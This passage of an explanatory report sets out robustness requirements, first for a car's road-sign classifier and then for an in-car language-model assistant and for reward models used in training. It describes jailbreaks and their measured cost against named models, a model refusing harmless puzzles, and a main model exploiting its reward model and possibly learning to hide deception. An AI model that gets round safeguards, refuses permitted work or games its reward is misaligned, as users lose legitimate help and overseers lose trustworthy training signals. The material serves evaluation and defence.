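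The carmaker can still use the idea for the software that acts on the classifier's output. Suppose the software receives one of 41 readings (40 signs or none), one of 20 map limits, one of 20 current limits, and yes-or-no signals from a confidence check and a visibility monitor. That makes 65,600 combinations, few enough to test every one. The carmaker could be certain that the software follows its rules, whatever the classifier outputs.

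### A failure budget

Engineers use a failure budget to calculate how often the whole system becomes dangerous from how often a component errs. Suppose the camera supplies 30 frames per second and the network labels one crop in each, producing 108,000 labels an hour. At one error per million frames, the network would make 0.108 errors an hour, or one about every nine hours.

The effect on the road depends on how those errors cluster. The calculation assumes that a car accepts a reading after three consecutive frames agree, the map fails to catch 1 per cent of accepted errors, and 1 per cent of the errors it misses are dangerous. Each of the fleet's 100,000 cars drives 365 hours a year. The first column treats every error as independent. In the second, errors come in runs of 30 frames because the network keeps misreading the same sign in the same light. In the third, errors come in the same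 runs, but the share that the map misses rises from 1 to 20 per cent.

| | Independent errors | Errors last one second | Errors last one second, weaker map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread frames per hour | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Errors accepted per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |
| Errors missed by the map per hour | 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000036 | 0.00072 |
| Dangerous events per year in the fleet | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 13 | 260 |

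The network misreads the same number of frames in all three cases. If errors were independent from frame to frame, it would almost never misread three in a row. When each error lasts a second, there are fewer separate errors, but the three-frame rule stops none of them.

The weaker map is realistic because maps and classifiers may fail in the same places. Roadworks bring temporary signs that are missing from the map and look unlike most signs the network was trained on. The budget therefore depends on how often the map is wrong where the classifier is wrong, which may be much more often than the map is wrong on average. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the map misses at most 1 per cent of the classifier's errors, the carmaker would need about 300 independent examples of such errors, and the map would have to catch every one.

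The requirement is simpler to state in signs than in frames. Suppose a car passes 20 signs an hour and, after combining all its frames of each sign, misreads one sign in 1,000. It then misreads 0.02 signs an hour. If the check against the map misses 1 per cent of these errors, the car acts on a wrong reading once in 5,000 hours. The carmaker could test this rate by requiring 15,000 hours of driving without a failure. Without a map, the car could misread only one sign in 100,000 to achieve the same rate.

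A rate of once in 5,000 hours might be acceptable while the driver remains responsible for the car's speed, but it would be far too high in a car without a driver.

This calculation covers only accidental errors. A vandal who knows about the map can choose a temporary sign that the map lacks, so the map may have no chance of catching the error. One sticker can also affect many cars. If 200 of the carmaker's cars pass a sign each day and a working sticker stays up for 30 days, it could cause 6,000 misreadings. The carmaker therefore needs a separate limit for stickers and a way to warn other cars about a sign once one car has found a conflict.

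### The completed road-sign requirement

"The sign classifier shall be robust" now becomes five parts. The numbers are illustrative.

1. **Errors.** The network errs if its label for a crop, altered or not, differs from the sign that the crop shows. Twenty readers judge a random sample of altered crops, and a sign counts as legible if at least 19 name the same one. Testers exclude illegible crops, after first retrying any pixel attack at half and a quarter of its strength. If they would have to exclude more than 5 per cent of crops, they must review the limits in part 2. In a separate set of 1,000 crops, software redraws one sign as another, and the network must give the new label for at least 98.5 per cent.

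2. **Inputs.** The requirement covers all 40 classes, on signs sampled at random from recorded drives in every country of sale. The attacker knows the network's parameters and can reach the sign but not the data inside the car.
   - Stickers: at most two rectangles, covering 256 of the 4,096 pixel positions in total, with any pattern.
   - Framing: shifts of 3 pixels, rotations of 7 degrees and scaling by 10 per cent.
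   - Fog, snow and fading: up to the strength at which 95 per cent of readers still name the sign.
   - Small pixel changes: up to 4/255 per value, on crops with a contrast of at least 16 levels.
   - Combinations: testers also apply stickers and pixel changes to tilted, faded and muddy crops, and keep some kinds of alteration secret.

3. **Limits.** The network must meet all of these:
   - at least 98.5 per cent of unaltered crops read correctly;
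   - at least 99.5 per cent of signs read correctly in at least 99 per cent of sampled conditions, or 99.9 per cent of conditions for stop signs;
   - for at least 80 per cent of signs, no permitted sticker that causes errors in more than 1 per cent of conditions;
   - at least 85 per cent robust accuracy under small pixel changes.

4. **Evidence.** The supplier sets pass marks before testing and names the network version, the attacks and their settings, and the source of the crops. It tests the version installed in the car, on the car's own chip. The tests include AutoAttack for pixel changes, an adaptive attack for stickers, and enough independent trials to support each limit on chance errors with 95 per cent confidence. Independent testers may use any other attack within part 2, and every error they confirm counts.

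5. **The rest of the car.** The car raises its speed limit only if an up-to-date map allows the new limit. It responds to a stop sign if either the map or the classifier reports one. If a reading is uncertain or illegible, or if visibility is too poor, the car keeps the lower of its current and map limits and tells the driver within two seconds. Testers replace the classifier's output with every possible wrong label, and the car must never exceed the map's limit or ignore a stop sign on the map. On the road, it may apply too high a limit or miss a stop sign at most once in 5,000 hours.

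The limits conflict with each other. Reading 99.5 per cent of signs correctly in 99 per cent of conditions means reading at least 98.5 per cent of the sampled crops correctly. The adversarially trained network in the carmaker's imagined trial would fail because its clean accuracy was only 97.8 per cent. If more training data do not close the gap, the carmaker should lower the target for small pixel changes, since that is only a screening test.

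The replacement test in part 5 is useful because its result does not depend on how robust the network is. It shows what the car does when the classifier fails completely, including under an attack nobody has thought of. The test covers only mapped signs, so the hourly limit still has to cover temporary and newly installed signs.

### Passing on paper and failing on the road

A supplier could meet this wording and still deliver an unsafe system in several ways:

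- The cropping software fails to find a sign, so the classifier never receives a crop to misread. Only tests of the whole car would show this.
- Most stop signs fall within the 20 per cent that a sticker can defeat. The supplier should report the sticker results for each class.
- The testers' sticker attack is too weak. They should first try it on an ordinary network and check that it succeeds almost every time.
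- The recorded drives come mostly from summer, or from before a country redesigned its signs. The carmaker should compare new recordings with the test set every few months.
- A software update, a new camera or a replacement windscreen changes the images or the network. Any such change should trigger a repeat of the relevant tests.
- The fallback interrupts drivers so often that they switch the system off. The carmaker should set a limit on false alarms per hour as well.

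Errors in the map may be the hardest failure to notice. Some map publishers update their speed limits from the cameras of passing cars. If those cars use the same classifier, its errors enter the map, and checking the classifier against the map will not reveal them. A single sticker could change the mapped limit for every car on that road, including cars whose cameras never capture the sign. The carmaker should trace the source of each map entry and count the map as an independent check only where the entry does not depend on the carmaker's own classifier.

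## Robustness requirements for language models

The carmaker also wants a voice assistant that answers drivers' questions and operates the locks, windows and navigation. It will use a large language model (LLM), a neural network that generates text. The model's developer has trained it to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making weapons, and has added filters that check its inputs and outputs. Engineers call these protections safeguards, and an input that gets past them a jailbreak. The carmaker would like to reuse its road-sign requirement, but that requirement's definition of an error, perturbation set and tests depend on features of images that text lacks.

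### Why the image standard does not carry over

Almost all pictures within a small norm ball around a clear picture have the same correct answer. Text has no comparable distance. "Lock the doors" and "unlock the doors" differ by two letters but require opposite actions, while "make sure nobody can get in" means much the same as the first command but shares no words with it. Attackers also have no reason to stay close to any original text. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers usually let attackers of language models write anything.

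The outputs are open-ended too. The sign classifier chooses among 40 labels, but a language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1,000 possible answers of 200 tokens. The model usually picks each token at random according to probabilities it has calculated, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. A requirement therefore has to cover the distribution of answers to a request.

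People also disagree about which answers are harmful. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that treat copying copyrighted text as a safety failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a benchmark partly measures what the developer intended, not how well the model resists attack. People also disagree about whether instructions have to work to count as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions would fail in practice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, describes a proposal to give more weight to answers that someone could realistically act on. A model that complies but gets the facts wrong would do badly on the first measure and better on the second.

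Testers can't read every answer, so they usually have another language model judge them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* compared four such judges with people's labels for 6,642 answers. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges' average accuracy was below 60 per cent, when guessing would give 50. The sample was unusually hard because it contained only answers that a fifth automatic judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the obvious refusals that are easy to judge. But flagged answers are what testers count as successful attacks, so the errors still distort the results.

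A judge's errors distort the measured success rate more when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that tries 10,000 variants of a request will almost certainly be counted as a success, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected one comparison of attacks for false alarms, the attack with the highest reported success rate dropped to the lowest.

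Attack testing gives only an upper bound on robustness, and that bound is looser for language models than for image models. Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many image defences, said in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* that two days are enough to tell whether an image defence works, but that probably nobody knows how to do the same for a language model. Text may be easier to defend because it gives an attacker fewer choices than pixels do, but attacks are also harder to find because tokens are discrete and an attacker cannot simply follow a gradient. Schwinn and colleagues report that automatic attacks often failed even against undefended models, and that people did better. Testers also cannot check an attack by confirming that it always succeeds when the input is unrestricted, because attacks on language models can fail even then.

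### The case for simpler objectives

Schwinn and colleagues warned in a February 2025 position paper that research on language models was about to repeat the history of image defences that seemed to work until others broke them. They expected the pattern to be harder to correct than it was for image defences, because testing large models is expensive and fewer outsiders will check published claims. Companies also change their models without notice, and an outsider cannot tell whether an attack stopped working because the model improved or because the company added a filter.

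Their main diagnosis is that tests of language models mix two problems. Alignment, in their sense, concerns what the model should do, while robustness concerns whether it keeps doing it under attack. A single score for "harmful answers under attack" depends on both, and on the choice of requests, the attack and the judge. They propose studying smaller problems separately:

- Test one narrow kind of failure at a time, such as whether a model told to use slurs does so. Software can detect a slur far more reliably than it can detect harm.
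- Measure an attack by a target that needs no judge. For example, a developer could train a model to reveal a secret key only after a particular hidden input. Testers know that a successful input exists, and anyone can check whether an attack has obtained the key.
- Use open models, fixed versions and shared leaderboards, so that others can repeat the results.

Like the L∞ ball for images, the hidden-key test is exact and repeatable, but success on it matters only if models that pass it also resist real attacks. Schwinn and colleagues discuss this objection. People working by hand have found simple rewordings that defeated most leading language models and that automatic attacks had missed. A test of the model alone also leaves out the filters and account monitoring that real attackers face.

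They present simple objectives as a complement to realistic tests, and a buyer needs both. Simple tests show whether an attack algorithm is effective, which makes its failure against a real product more informative. Realistic tests can find kinds of failure that nobody thought to define. The carmaker could use a simple test to compare two versions of the assistant, but should not approve either on that test alone.

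### No harmful answer to any prompt

The closest equivalent of the strict criterion is that the model never gives a harmful answer to any prompt. Almost no language model can meet this criterion if it is taken literally. The final softmax usually gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text, including harmful text, has some chance of appearing. A developer can remove the least likely tokens or filter the output, but meeting the criterion then depends on a filter that can make mistakes.

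A model that refuses everything would meet the robustness requirement, just as a constant classifier passes a consistency test, so the requirement must also include a minimum rate of useful answers to harmless requests. Excessive caution makes a model less useful. In one test of simple, harmless puzzles, described below, Claude Opus 5.5 refused on 1.6 per cent of tries.

No system in the largest government testing programme with published results has met this standard. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced systems since 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that AISI found a universal jailbreak (one that works across many harmful requests) for every system whose safeguards it tested.

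Developers have adopted less absolute aims. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with published policies for evaluating severe risks and limiting them through safeguards and other measures. But there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they should improve as models become more capable, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI.

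### A failure rate on a fixed test set

Testers can compare models' robustness by using a fixed set of prompts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds, using prompts that the company keeps private so that developers cannot train on them. In November 2026, attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon.

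Attackers can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts on the first model and 12 on the second. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each refusal may need fewer, while one who repeats a weak attack may never succeed. *EvalSafetyGap* separates success per attempt, success within a fixed number of attempts, and time to first success. It also warns that a low rate with one set of prompts or one judge does not establish broad robustness.

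*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the industry group MLCommons, proposes a different measure, the "Resilience Gap", which compares a model's safety with and without attempted jailbreaks. Like the ISO/IEC draft's measure of decline, it should accompany the failure rate under attack, not replace it.

A fixed test set suits ordinary use best, because ordinary users do not search for failures. The carmaker could sample real conversations and apply the same statistics as for fog, so testing against a limit of one failure in 10,000 would again require about 30,000 conversations without a failure. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one conversation in 1,000, people would have to read only about 30 false alarms. They would also have to read a sample of the unflagged answers to check for failures the judge misses.

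### How much effort an attack takes

Computer security has long measured protection by its work factor, the effort an attacker needs to break it. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. They imagine one model that complies with a harmful request immediately and another that resists nine attempts and complies on the tenth. Both fail equally if the measure is success within ten attempts. They propose instead plotting the share of successful attacks against the number of arithmetic operations spent, and reporting how much computation it takes for half of the attacks to succeed.

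By this measure, a gradient-based attack took 20 times as much computation on a model with 7 billion parameters as on one with half a billion. Most of that difference comes from the computation needed for each attempt, because the larger model has about 14 times as many parameters and the formula treats the computation needed to run a model as proportional to that number. A comparison of safeguards should therefore report the number of attempts as well as the total computation.

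Measures of computation also leave out human skill, which AISI measures in hours of expert work. Its testers compared two systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system and more than 7 hours in the second, about 40 times as long. AISI also found that some recent systems were still easy to defeat, and that the same system could be much weaker outside biology. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack, and the effort companies put into safeguards seemed to matter more.

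FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, measures in dollars how much effort it takes to attack a model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) ranked four leading models by the estimated cost of reliably jailbreaking them for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest area cost $24. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The organisation also published a minimum standard for safeguards, built entirely from defences that other developers had adopted.

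Effort is a better measure than a failure rate for deliberate misuse, because it describes what an attacker would have to do. It also allows for progress short of perfection. AISI argues that strong safeguards can delay cheap, widespread misuse and give society time to prepare. But a specification that uses effort has to deal with several problems:

- The measured effort is only an upper bound on the least effort needed, since a better attacker might be faster. The $14,000 figure is the point up to which testing found nothing, not the price of a successful attack.
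- Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can copy it. The expert who took 10 minutes used a weakness that was already public. The requirement should therefore limit how long a developer may take to repair a known weakness.
- Harm varies more than effort does. A cost of $14,000 may deter a bored teenager but not a well-funded group.
- If the developer releases the model's parameters, users can cheaply remove the refusals and switch off the filters. Effort measured through the developer's own service then says little about the released model.

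### Consistency across rewordings

A driver who asks the assistant to lock the car should get the same result every time, however the request is phrased. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this reliability on 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

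The strictest measure is the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in all. If c of the six answers to a question are correct, the chance that four drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One wrong answer in six cuts this chance from 1 to 5/15, or a third. Kelly and colleagues multiply the four chances in each family and average the results over all families.

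| Model | Correct on a single try (%) | Correct on all 16 tries in a family (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on single tries but averaged 86 per cent on the stricter measure. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind across families.

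GPT-6.2 Astra's errors clustered on a few questions, so it scored higher on the stricter measure than the roughly 70 per cent expected if errors had been independent across tries. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. Repeating a question and taking the majority answer could help only with questions the model sometimes gets right.

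Some variants have a different answer from the original, so the test is closer to the error-region definition than to the prediction-change definition. It can therefore detect when a model reacts too little to a change. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model missed the changed detail and either solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise. An image classifier makes the same kind of error when it still outputs "40" after someone has redrawn the sign as a 45.

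The test results apply only partly to the voice assistant, for two reasons. First, Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a group of earlier models had failed, so error rates on everyday questions should be lower. Second, 73 per cent of wrong answers came from misreading pictures, and a voice assistant seldom has to read pictures. The top nine models scored 83 to 97 per cent on families of text-only questions.

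People are not perfectly consistent either. Individual raters answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. Someone who did equally well on each variant, with independent errors, would get all four right only 68 per cent of the time on a single try. But for a command that unlocks a car, the carmaker can reasonably ask for more than human consistency.

No attacker chose these questions to defeat a particular model, so a high score is no evidence that safeguards will hold. Consistency is a requirement for reliable service, and the carmaker needs it in addition to the others. An illustrative specification for the assistant could read:

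| Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Fewer than one harmful answer in 10,000 sampled conversations, and useful answers to at least 99 per cent of harmless requests |
| Deliberate misuse | Independent experts with 40 hours and current AI tools find no universal jailbreak in any listed category, and the developer repairs reported ones within a week |
| Rewordings | For 99 per cent of vehicle commands, the right action on four tries of each of four wordings |

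The software that operates the locks should also enforce its own rules, so that no output from the model can open a door while the vehicle is moving fast.

### Models trained against another model's judgement

During training, the language model itself can play a role similar to that of a human attacker. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The training algorithm then adjusts the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. If the reward model gives some bad answers high scores, the algorithm can find and reinforce those answers, much as gradient descent finds adversarial examples.

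Many plans for keeping advanced AI safe use helper models to train or check a main model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) argues that these plans will fail if the helpers' weaknesses remain, because all current machine-learning systems are exploitable and training often rewards the main model for exploiting its helper. The paper rates the risk as high for learned reward models and for schemes in which models help people supervise other models. It rates the risk as low to medium for imitating human examples, where training rewards only similarity to the examples, and for auditing tools, whose results are not directly used to train the main model.

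FAR.AI's experiments with the board game Go gave reason to doubt that greater capability would remove the problem. Its researchers trained an opponent with less than 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo, a Go program. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo 97 per cent of the time. Go is a strong test in one respect, because Go programs are built solely to resist opponents. But the opponent had the advantage of training against a fixed program, and a main model loses that advantage if its developer keeps updating the reward model.

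The main reply is therefore that a reward model only has to be right about the answers that the main model actually produces at each stage. When the main model starts to exploit an error, the bad answers appear in the samples that people rate, and developers use those ratings to correct the reward model. Poor robustness then makes training less efficient, because people have to supply more ratings, but it does not make training fail.

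Developers also limit how far the main model may move between corrections. A common training objective is to maximise

the average reward − β · KL(new model ‖ original model),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as before, and β sets the penalty for departing from the original model. Suppose that a reward model gives ordinary answers 1 point but mistakenly gives 10 points to a bad answer that the original model produces once in a million times. With β = 1, the best solution to this objective gives the bad answer 0.8 per cent of the time. With β = 0.5, it gives the bad answer 98.5 per cent of the time. The reward model is equally flawed in both cases, and almost flawless on the original model's answers. How much the flaw matters depends on how hard training pushes against it.

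The reply assumes that people can recognise the bad answers, which becomes harder when the main model knows more than they do. It also assumes that corrections arrive fast enough. If each correction fixes a single error and thousands of similar errors remain, developers could need more ratings than they can afford, and explicit adversarial training has so far left models vulnerable. The dispute is partly about how well corrections generalise, which experiments can measure, and partly about whether a temporary mistake does lasting damage. If training briefly rewards deception, later corrections might remove the deception, with only some training wasted, or might teach the model to hide it better, which would make the model dangerous.

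Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the main model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. They remove the explicit target but derive from the same objective, so similar errors could persist in a less visible form. A more cautious procedure would train the main model for a short time, collect ratings of its new answers and correct the reward model. It would then return the main model to its earlier state and repeat the training, so that the effects of rewarding bad answers did not carry over. The extra time needed would show how much the reward model's lack of robustness slows training.

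FAR.AI set a much lower bar than the strict criterion. It would consider robustness solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still trick them into causing limited losses. In 2023 it gave a 20 per cent chance of reaching that point before AI transforms society, 45 per cent of reaching it afterwards and 35 per cent of never reaching it. It therefore favoured training methods that tolerate exploitable helpers. According to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a July 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, has since become less pessimistic about one part of the problem, defences against human misuse.

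A developer can check for exploitation by having people rate a fresh sample of the main model's answers at each stage of training. If the reward model's scores keep rising while people's ratings level off or fall, the main model has begun to exploit the reward model, and the developer should correct it before training further.
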